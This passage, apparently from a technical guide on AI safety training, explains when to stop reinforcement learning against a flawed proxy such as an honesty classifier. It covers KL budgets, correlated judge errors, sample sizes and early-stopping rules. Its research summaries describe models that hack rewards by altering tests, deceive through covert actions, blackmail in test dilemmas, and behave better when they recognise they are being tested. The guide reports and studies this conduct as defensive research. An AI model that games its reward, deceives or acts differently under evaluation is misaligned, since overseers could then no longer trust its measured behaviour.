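up to a constant factor. The smaller of K and ln(pM) limits the gain, so K should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one pays for divergence that the data can't turn into improvement.

The proof of the upper limit treats K and M separately. For K, the reference policy chooses without knowing the target values, so the value V it obtains, measured from the mean, is normal and satisfies E[e^(tV)] = e^(t²σ²/2) for every t > 0. By a standard inequality, a policy within K nats of the reference can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since d = √K when the whole budget is used, the bound also limits α in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n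 curve. If the target is normal and measured in its own standard deviations, α can't exceed √2, or about 1.41.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about the other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can at best find the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which has an expected value of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

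To show that a policy can get close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues select about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which takes at most M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. About p√(2M) of the ranked responses are relevant to a prompt. The policy draws up to e^K of these at random and returns the highest-ranked one. This uses at most K nats of KL divergence, and the gain approaches σ√(2K) for large K until the ranked responses run out. If the labels are noisy, the policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the resulting loss vanishes as M grows.

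The largest useful KL budget is therefore between ln(p√(2M)) and ln(1 + 2pM). For M = 300,000 and p = 1, these are about 6.7 and 13.3 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 1.2 nats to the lower figure and 2.3 to the upper.

The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. The proxy it constructs is the best possible estimate of the target given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the average value of the target. The declines that Gao and colleagues saw must come from proxies that are worse estimates than this. A team that exceeds the budget might lose nothing or a great deal, and the theorem can't be used to predict which will happen.

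To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them up, and varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. A curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. An idealized KL-penalized policy gave almost the same results. When noise flipped a third of the labels, the curve explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

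These fits are strong evidence that the peak gain grows very slowly with data. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a plain ln M fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, and slightly better with noisy labels. With clean labels, though, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better. The fits cover the height of the peak but not its location, so the advice to increase K with ln(pM) rests mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences or actual reinforcement learning.

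### When there is no gold measure

Fitting the curve's α and β requires measuring the target, but for most safety properties nobody has a gold measure. The proxy's own scores don't help, because they keep rising after the target has peaked. Gao and colleagues also couldn't find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

The team with the honesty classifier could copy the synthetic set-up by training a large lie detector as the gold measure and smaller ones as proxies. This would show how far a small detector can be pushed before it disagrees with the large one. But lies that fool both detectors would count as honest answers, so the estimated peak would probably come too late. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own experiments, which don't capture differences between the gold labels and what people want, as when a rater picks an answer that only looks right.

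One of their examples shows the gap clearly. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 chose a serious definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

Raychev and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a gold judge that had matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. In one setting, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its gold-rated peak began with the same line. They also asked a different model to compare the best policies trained by the two kinds of judge. The policies trained by verdict-only judges, which the gold judge had clearly favoured, won 42 of 80 comparisons. A peak in one learned judge's ratings may not be a peak in another's, let alone in people's.

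A team that can't measure the target but can recognize reward hacking can instead try to predict when hacking will take over a training run. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) do this in *SimHack*, defining the takeover as the first step where at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. They trained models on programming problems with a known loophole, such as being able to supply their own test function. Their simulator tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure on each prompt. It learns from earlier runs how reinforcing an outcome on one prompt shifts the probabilities on the others.

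Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion under eight new training set-ups. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when the onset was estimated from five real runs of each set-up. The hacking rate before training did not reliably predict the onset, and generating more answers per prompt could bring it forward. For a safety proxy, though, a run in which half the outputs are hacks is well past any sensible stopping point, and the target may have peaked long before. The method also needs a detector that catches the hacks, and a team worried about lies that its classifier misses doesn't have one.

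The team can still estimate the limit set by the data, because it depends on M and p rather than on measurements of the target. For a classifier trained on N labelled answers instead of comparisons, the same argument gives a limit of ln(1 + pN), which is about 3.9 nats for 5,000 answers and p = 0.01. The team has to guess p and trust the labels. If the labellers mistook a lie for the truth, the real limit is lower.

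For a yes-or-no property such as honesty, the reference policy's behaviour gives a tighter figure. A policy that is honest with probability q needs only ln(1/q) nats of divergence to become perfectly honest, or 0.51 nats in the earlier example. Reinforcement learning will usually use more, but if a run has used 20 nats to make such a model honest, most of that divergence comes from other changes in its answers, and the team should find out what they are.

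## Preparing the held-out measure

A team that can't measure honesty directly can still check the proxy against a held-out measure at each checkpoint. A gap between the two is a good reason to stop only if the held-out measure changes when honesty changes, makes its errors on different answers than the proxy does, and is precise enough to show a small decline. Otherwise, both scores can keep climbing while the model becomes less honest.

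### Tracking the target

A test can be a poor held-out measure even if its questions are kept out of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained the model on tens of thousands of new dilemmas with a similar structure. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15% with the first version of the training data, to about 3% when the example responses reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with more data. This kind of training brought no improvement on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

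They also trained a model on conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma. This reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as the first kind of training did, with one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also had the best overall audit result of those they compared, so the audits revealed a difference that the test score didn't. With the first kind of training, audit results stopped improving but didn't fall, so a plateau in a held-out measure can be a warning sign.

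A team can test whether a candidate measure responds to the target by making copies of the model worse by known amounts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and measured how often each copy turned down chances to gain resources or autonomy it didn't need. With reasoning off, that rate fell by about 5, 15, 30 and 43 percentage points as the harmful share rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no fall until the share reached 90%. In a preliminary run, the average over seven traits hardly moved while this trait fell by about 18 points.

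The team with the honesty classifier could fine-tune copies of its model on data with increasing shares of answers that deny a recorded incident, then check that the held-out measure falls as that share rises. It should test with reasoning both on and off, and look at honesty separately rather than only as part of an overall safety score.

### Errors that differ from the proxy's

A second judge that makes the same mistakes as the first adds very little, and Wong and colleagues found that judges can fail together even when only one is used in training. In three of their runs, the training judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges from other developers, not used in training, dropped by 34%, 33% and 30%. The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the last one is 12% to 48%), and Wong and colleagues say that weak judges or prompts may explain the result. Taken at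 face value, though, the other judges lost about three-quarters as much accuracy as the training judge, so comparing the judges with each other would have revealed only a small gap.

Judges also share errors before anyone trains against them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges on pairs of answers with trusted labels. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each chose the right answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Leading judges from different providers were about as correlated as Google's models were with each other, so using different companies' models didn't help. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds more overlap in errors among accurate models, but it also finds more among models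 from the same developer, which gives some reason to change providers anyway.

Correlation matters so much here because optimization favours the proxy's mistakes. Suppose the proxy and a held-out judge each miss a share m of the reference model's lies, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Among lies that get past the proxy, the held-out judge then misses a share

m + ρ(1 − m).

If m is 10%, this share is also 10% when the errors are independent, about 16% when their correlation is 0.07, and about 60% when it is 0.56.

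Suppose optimization lowers honesty from 90% to 87%, and the proxy misses all the remaining lies. If the held-out judge also wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, it passes 86.5% of answers before optimization. With a correlation of 0.07, the pass rate falls to 84.8%, as it should. With a correlation of 0.56, it rises to 90.5%, so the held-out measure improves by four points while the model becomes less honest.

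Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be very accurate to detect change, because its constant errors cancel when it scores a model before and after. This is a good argument when the drift is a side effect of other training. It fails in the example above, where the judge's miss rate rises from 10% to 60% because the lies have changed. Kaplan allows for a version of this problem, noting that a change entirely within the judge's blind spots will go undetected.

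Adding judges helps less than one would expect because their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

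Mixing strong and weak judges works better. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six leading ones. But a different type of judge may add less independence than it seems to. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and reports that the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

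The team can estimate how often the two measures miss the same lies by running both on a small set of answers that trusted labels identify as lies, then counting how many of the proxy's misses the held-out measure also misses. If the proxy misses 10% of lies, 500 lies give about 50 misses to examine. Some of these answers should come from a short optimization run, because the overlap on the reference model's answers may understate the overlap on answers that training makes more common.

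### How many cases to score

Even a sound measure is useless for stopping if its noise is larger than the decline the team needs to see. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. For two checkpoints that answer honestly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, scored on separate sets of questions, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

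The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power). For a fall from 90% to 87%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2031/0.0009, or about 1,770 cases per checkpoint. With 200 cases, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the rate dropped to about 80% or lower. Missing a decline is usually worse than stopping slightly early, so the team may want 95% power, which takes about 2,930 cases.

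Many published comparisons ignore this kind of noise. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such tests, a two-point gap between models is often within the noise even when the test has a few thousand questions.

The easiest improvement is to ask every checkpoint the same questions. Some questions tend to elicit lies from every checkpoint and others from none, so comparing checkpoints question by question removes part of the noise. If two checkpoints' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the number of cases needed drops from 1,770 to about 890.

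Near-duplicate questions make a measure less precise than its size suggests. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a set with that much overlap would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that calculation implies. A thousand rewordings of 50 incidents therefore give a much less precise estimate than a thousand separate incidents.

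The calculation so far assumes a judge that never errs. With the judge described earlier, which misses 10% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers, a three-point fall in honesty lowers the pass rate by only 2.55 points, even if the judge's error rates stay constant. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 3,030 cases. It would take about 40,000 with a judge that is right only 66% of the time on both lies and honest answers, roughly the accuracy of the small open models in Hossain and colleagues' comparison. To get a judge accurate enough to use, a team may have to accept one that is somewhat correlated with the proxy.

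Kaplan found that the scorer contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, and concluded that adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge does. That figure covers the judge's inconsistency when it scores the same answer twice. It leaves out answers that the judge gets wrong every time, which make the decline look smaller than it is.

Before relying on the measure, the team should also score one unchanged checkpoint twice. In Kaplan's experiments, two samples of 180 answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The same model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which could hide the decline in this example or be mistaken for it. Running all the checkpoints on one server instance avoids this second source of variation.

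### Comparing the candidates

Four kinds of measure are realistic for a team with an honesty classifier. The costs and delays below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Cost | Delay | Errors it probably shares with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | high for every checkpoint | days | lies that also fooled the people who labelled the proxy's training data |
| Another model as judge | low | minutes to hours | many, especially if both are highly accurate models |
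| New scenarios scored by a judge | high to write, low to run | weeks to write, then hours | the judge's errors, but fewer that depend on familiar situations |
| Broad audit | high to build or commission | hours if automated, weeks if outsiders do it | the errors of any model judge it uses |

Reviewing 1,770 answers at three minutes each would take one person about 89 hours per checkpoint, so people are more useful for checking the held-out judge. In the example with a correlation of 0.56, about 1% of the answers the judge passed were lies at the start, and about 9% were lies after optimization. A reviewer who read 200 passed answers at each point would expect to find about 2 lies before optimization and 17 after, and each review would take ten hours. This check works well when the reviewer can look up the truth, as with the internal notes in the finance chief's case, but badly when the reviewer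 has to go by how convincing an answer sounds.

Human reviewers also tend to repeat each other's mistakes less than models do. Nine model judges had an effective number of 2.2 to 2.5, while Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators on the same kind of questions was 4.0 to 5.8.

New scenarios are most informative when their writers haven't seen the training cases. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a project with the evaluation group Apollo Research that trained models not to take covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Different researchers built the test environments independently, with different methods and for different uses. On those tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. On conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, deception fell only from 31.4%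 to 14.2%. The two results aren't directly comparable because they come from different methods, but a team that had looked only at the first would have expected far too large a drop in the second.

Audits cover more kinds of failure, but still a limited number. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their audits miss. Using models as judges can also weaken an audit. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that some of the judges in Anthropic's alignment assessment were very similar to the model they assessed.

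A sensible arrangement is to use an accurate judge from a different developer on every checkpoint, have people read a sample of the outputs it passes, and keep one set of new scenarios or an audit for the final candidates. Using a held-out set to choose between models makes it slightly less independent each time, so the new scenarios or audit should stay unused for as long as possible.

### When the model recognizes the test

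All of these measures are reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. If it recognizes tests and behaves better in them, the proxy and the held-out measure can both rise while the target stays the same or falls.

Suppose a model recognizes half of the held-out cases as tests and is always honest in those, but is honest only 80% of the time otherwise, so it scores 90%. If training raises the recognition rate to 80%, the score rises to 96% even though honesty in real use is still 80%. If honesty in real use falls to 70% at the same time, the score still rises to 94%. Both measures are now wrong for the same reason, which is that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, so a better judge or a larger sample doesn't help.

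The evidence that models can recognize tests is strong. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models often do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use better than chance. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

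It is less certain whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI edited models' written reasoning and found that the models took covert actions more often when it removed thoughts about being tested, and less often when it added them. Such thoughts became more frequent after the training against covert actions and after ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities. Part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have occurred because the models got better at recognising tests.

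Other results point to smaller effects. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Kaplan's own questions closely resembled tests, but the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the rest. These results don't rule out a model that hides its behaviour on purpose, as Kaplan acknowledges about the last one.

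The results may be mixed because a model that recognizes a test doesn't always act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognizing a test and acting on it as separate abilities, and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which one was measured. Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough either, because Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model didn't always say so when it recognized one.

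For a stopping decision, the change in recognition during training matters most. A constant rate of recognition makes the held-out score too high, but a decline in honesty will still show, though it will look smaller than it is. If the rate rises, the score can improve even when honesty hasn't. The team should therefore measure recognition at each checkpoint, using both what the model writes and, where possible, a classifier on its internal activity. If recognition rises along with the held-out score, the team shouldn't treat the higher score as evidence of greater honesty.

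A team can also make the tests harder to recognize. Li and colleagues' benchmark measures how detectable a set of test cases is, so a team can use it to choose between sets. Kaplan recommends drawing questions unpredictably from real use. The honesty team would mix real staff questions into ordinary traffic, each with the internal notes that were in the prompt at the time. A team could also intervene inside the model to suppress its recognition of tests. Kaplan describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Because they had planted the behaviour themselves, this is an easier case than a model that learned to distinguish tests from real use during its own training.

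## Stopping when the proxy and the held-out measure diverge

A held-out measure that tracks honesty can show a team when further training on the proxy stops helping. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed this when training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A cheap language model judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and that score was the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another developer also graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from a peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points.

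Yang and colleagues base their diagnosis on the direction of the two curves, not the gap between them. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount shifts its whole curve but can't make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the model changes could still mislead them.

### The procedure

1. Save the model's weights at fixed intervals, starting with the reference policy.
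2. Score every checkpoint on the proxy and the held-out measure, using the same questions each time.
3. After each evaluation, test for a decline in the held-out measure with a rule chosen before the run.
4. Stop training when the decline meets the rule.
5. Go back to the checkpoint with the best held-out score.
6. Score that checkpoint and the reference policy on new questions.

The last step is necessary because the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate. If the true honesty rate stays at 88% across eight checkpoints and the team scores each on 1,000 questions, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. If the chosen checkpoint's advantage disappears on new questions, the team should keep the reference policy.

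Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't repair the proxy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward gave separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. The training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of held-out questions answered exactly right fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length didn't prevent another collapse, because the reward's structure hadn't changed.

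### Prechelt's stopping criteria

Early stopping began as a defence against overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples and gets worse on new ones. Developers set aside some examples as a validation set and measure the network's error on them during training. The simplest rule is to stop as soon as this error is higher than at the previous check.

Prechelt shows in *Early Stopping* (1998) why that rule is too simple. On one real problem, the validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The lowest minimum, at epoch 205, was only 1.1% lower than the one at epoch 45.

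Prechelt compares three families of criteria. Let E(t) be the validation error after epoch t, and E_opt(t) the lowest validation error so far. The first family stops when the generalization loss, which is the percentage rise above that lowest error, exceeds a threshold α:

GL(t) = 100 · (E(t)/E_opt(t) − 1) > α.

The second divides this loss by recent training progress, measured over the last k epochs as

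P_k(t) = 1000 · (mean training error / lowest training error − 1),

and stops when GL(t)/P_k(t) > α. The reasoning is that a rise in validation error is more likely to reverse while the training error is still falling quickly.

The third family stops training when the validation error has risen s times in a row, however small the rises. Prechelt measured the validation error every five epochs. Whichever criterion ends the run, the weights with the lowest validation error are kept.

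In 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, slower stopping criteria reduced the error on new examples by about 4% but took about four times as long. Prechelt therefore recommends fast criteria unless a small improvement is worth a lot of extra training. No family of criteria had a large advantage overall.

Another common rule, known as patience, stops training after a set number of checkpoints without a new best score. A small recovery doesn't reset the count, as it would under a rule that counts successive declines.

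### When the objective is wrong

Overfitting comes from having too little data, and Prechelt cites theoretical work showing that early stopping is useless when examples are very plentiful. More data doesn't fix a flawed objective. A model that has learned to phrase lies so that the honesty classifier misses them will also score well on new questions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the training judge's score kept rising on questions outside the training set, and only the second judge's score fell. The honesty team therefore needs a different measure as well as different questions.

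Prechelt's second family is also a poor choice here. It tolerates a larger loss when training progress is fast, but fast progress on a flawed proxy while the held-out score falls is what reward hacking looks like. The other two families carry over more easily because they use only the held-out measure.

### Two rules on one run

In this invented run, the honesty team saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and scores it on 1,000 questions. The error is the share of answers that the held-out judge labels dishonest.

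| Checkpoint | Proxy score | Held-out honesty | Error | Generalization loss | Successive rises in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 76 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 81 | 82% | 18% | 5.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 85 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 88 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 91 | 87% | 13% | 8.3% | 1 |
| 7 | 93 | 85% | 15% | 25% | 2 |
| 8 | 95 | 80% | 20% | 67% | 3 |

Stopping when the generalization loss exceeds 5% ends the run at checkpoint 3 and restores checkpoint 2, where honesty is 83%. Stopping after two successive rises in error ends the run at checkpoint 7 and restores checkpoint 5, where honesty is 88%.

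The first rule loses five points because of a one-point dip, which is well within the noise for 1,000 questions. Generalization loss is a relative measure, so it is too sensitive when errors are rare. A rise in error from 2% to 3% counts as a loss of 50%. For a safety measure, a threshold set in percentage points and larger than the noise is better. A threshold of 20% would also have worked in this run, stopping at checkpoint 7.

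Waiting for a third rise would have taken 50 more training steps and one more evaluation. The run would have ended at checkpoint 8 and still returned to checkpoint 5.

### How false alarms accumulate

Noise alone can produce a series of declines. If a model's honesty is constant and its readings have independent errors, four readings are equally likely to fall in any of 24 orders (ignoring ties). Only one of these orders declines at every step, so the chance of three successive declines is about 4%.

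A longer run has more places for such a series to begin. For eight readings, 33,333 of the 40,320 possible orderings do not contain three successive declines, according to *Number of permutations avoiding the consecutive pattern 1234*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The remaining 17% would cause a false alarm. OEIS's *Number of permutations of n elements not containing the consecutive pattern 123* gives the equivalent counts for two declines.

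| Readings | Chance of two successive declines | Chance of three successive declines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 4% |
| 8 | 67% | 17% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% |

Stopping a run on a false alarm loses little honesty if honesty was flat, though the team may wrongly conclude that its proxy has failed. The loss is larger if honesty was rising too slowly to show through the noise, because the team gives up the remaining gain.

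The team can reduce this drawback by pausing the run after two declines instead of ending it. It can then compare the latest checkpoint with the best one on enough new questions to detect a three-point fall reliably. If the comparison doesn't confirm the fall, the team can resume training where it paused, provided it saved the optimizer's state along with the weights.

### EvalStop

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a successive-decline rule to cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. When a training run's downstream evaluation score falls k times in a row, the system ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors. The default for reinforcement learning from human feedback is k = 2.

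Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop in a simulator, not on real training runs. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, the hacking runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, the healthy runs, it rose to the end with some noise. The system evaluated each run after every 15% of its planned length. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the hacking runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at 65% of its length caught all the hacking runs but also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the hacking runs, because the loss levelled off in healthy runs too.

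More noise made EvalStop less reliable. When the standard deviation of the evaluation noise was 0.05, it stopped 7.2% of healthy runs and caught 88.9% of hacking runs. At 0.12, it stopped 14.0% of healthy runs and caught 69.6% of hacking runs. The simulated noise was independent from one checkpoint to the next, and Zhang and colleagues expect correlated noise to cause more false alarms.

The 1.5% figure also depends on every healthy run rising to the end. The permutation count puts the same rule's false-alarm rate at about 52% on a flat run with six readings. A team whose honesty score has levelled off should expect a rate closer to 52%.

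Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. Those results don't cover false alarms, though, and more frequent readings give noise more chances to look like a decline. At the default evaluation interval, k = 4 almost never stopped a run, because few readings came after the peak.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which a reward-hacking detector determined when to stop training Llama2-7B. The resulting model did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4 than models trained on the same kind of reward without early stopping, with or without a KL penalty. This is some evidence for stopping early in real training, but the signal came from a specialized detector rather than a series of falling scores.

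### Stopping too early or too late

If the held-out measure is sound, stopping too late or too early does fairly little harm. A team that stops too late wastes computing time but can go back to a better checkpoint. Stopping too early gives up some improvement, though the team can resume if it saved what it needs. Even stopping well before the peak can preserve most of the benefit, as with the best-of-n curve.

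Stopping late is much more dangerous if the held-out measure can also fail. Each additional checkpoint is another chance for training to produce a model whose lies get past both the classifier and the held-out judge. If the held-out score declines, developers can return to the checkpoint where it was highest, but a model that deceives the judge may have the highest score and be the one they select.

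A team can include this difference in its rule. If stopping unnecessarily costs c_early and continuing through a real decline costs c_late, it should stop when the probability of a real decline exceeds

c_early / (c_early + c_late).

If continuing through a real decline is ten times as harmful as stopping when there is none, the team would stop once the probability of a decline passes 1/11, or about 9%, which is far short of proof. These harms are hard to estimate, but an honesty team will usually have reason to choose a more cautious rule than Prechelt, who was weighing training time against a few per cent of error. When no held-out measure is trustworthy, the team has to use a worst-case bound.

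### Sudden drops between checkpoints

Reward hacking can spread faster than a team runs evaluations. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter model on writing exercises and secretly rewarded it for using an irrelevant word, such as "silver". The word was almost absent at first, then spread to about half of the outputs in roughly 20 steps of a 100-step run. A word's initial rarity delayed its spread but didn't prevent it. In a separate set of story-writing runs, "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% of outputs before training to 47.7% by step 100.

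In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found similarly fast changes on arithmetic puzzles where a model could alter the test instead of solving the problem. They first fine-tuned models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. Several models then went from almost no hacking to exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training.

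With a checkpoint every 50 steps, a takeover like the one with "silver" could happen between two evaluations, and a rule that counts only successive declines might miss it. If honesty falls from 88% to 40% and stays there, the next reading could be 41%, which would reset the count to zero. The team should therefore stop after a single fall clearly larger than the noise, as well as after several smaller ones.

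Small checks between full evaluations are enough to catch a large drop. With 100 questions, a drop from 88% to 44% is about seven times the standard error of the difference, so the team could run such a check every 10 steps. The team would still need the full set to detect a drop of a few points.

Copying the stopping step from an earlier run is risky. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that the onset of hacking varied even when they repeated the same recipe. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Four orderings they chose with their simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four baseline orderings. The rate of correct solutions without hacking, measured before the onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. A better training order can therefore make a later stop worthwhile.

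### Plateaus that never become declines

A held-out score can level off while the proxy keeps rising. A rule that waits for the held-out score to decline may then stop the run only by chance. As a fallback, Prechelt stopped training when training progress had almost ceased, but the proxy may keep rising long after honesty has stopped improving.

A plateau can also come shortly before hacking. Prime Intellect found that the hidden word spread most readily when the model could no longer improve on the stated task, because it either already had full marks or found the task too hard. Khalifa and colleagues saw some models turn to exploitation after their true reward levelled off, while others abandoned correct solutions they could previously find.

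A patience rule works better in this case. The team could stop after four consecutive checkpoints fail to beat the best score by at least one point. Noise triggers a patience rule more easily than a rule that counts declines. If four readings come from a flat run, there is a one in four chance that none of the last three beats the first, compared with a one in 24 chance of three successive declines. But stopping is right on a real plateau, because more optimization adds risk without increasing measured honesty.

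A correctness score can stay flat while accuracy collapses. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward based only on citations, legal vocabulary and length. The smoothed proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7. They also tracked correctness, with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and this score stayed near zero throughout. But accuracy on separate test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The correctness score barely moved because guessing and never answering both average about zero. Plotting accuracy and the answer rate separately would have revealed the change.

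The collapse may have happened because the 256-token limit cut off the answer. The reward favoured longer responses than the limit allowed, and the answer had to come last. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell whether truncation or a learned refusal to answer caused the collapse, and they trained only one model, once.

Three early checkpoints, at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, had accuracies of 50%, 44% and 33% on 84 held-out questions. A rule that stops training after two successive declines would have ended the run at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through. With so few questions, the first decline could have been noise, but the total fall of 17 points was harder to dismiss. Going back to step 15 would have restored the 50% accuracy, but the reference policy (the model before training) was at least as accurate, which made it the best checkpoint with this proxy.

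## Stopping without a reliable held-out measure

A team that can't trust any held-out measure can either assume the worst about the target and stop as soon as further training could lower it, or watch for signs of reward hacking during the run and stop when they appear. The worst-case approach comes with a proof, but it depends on a number that is very hard to estimate for a language model. Signs of reward hacking are easier to compute but provide no guarantee.

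### Policies as points in a space

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the policy's expected return (its total discounted reward) is

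J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so moving a given distance in a given direction always changes the return by the same amount. The proxy and the target are fixed directions in this space, and the angle θ between them measures how much they disagree. Karwowski and colleagues calculate this angle after removing any part of a reward that contributes the same return under every policy.

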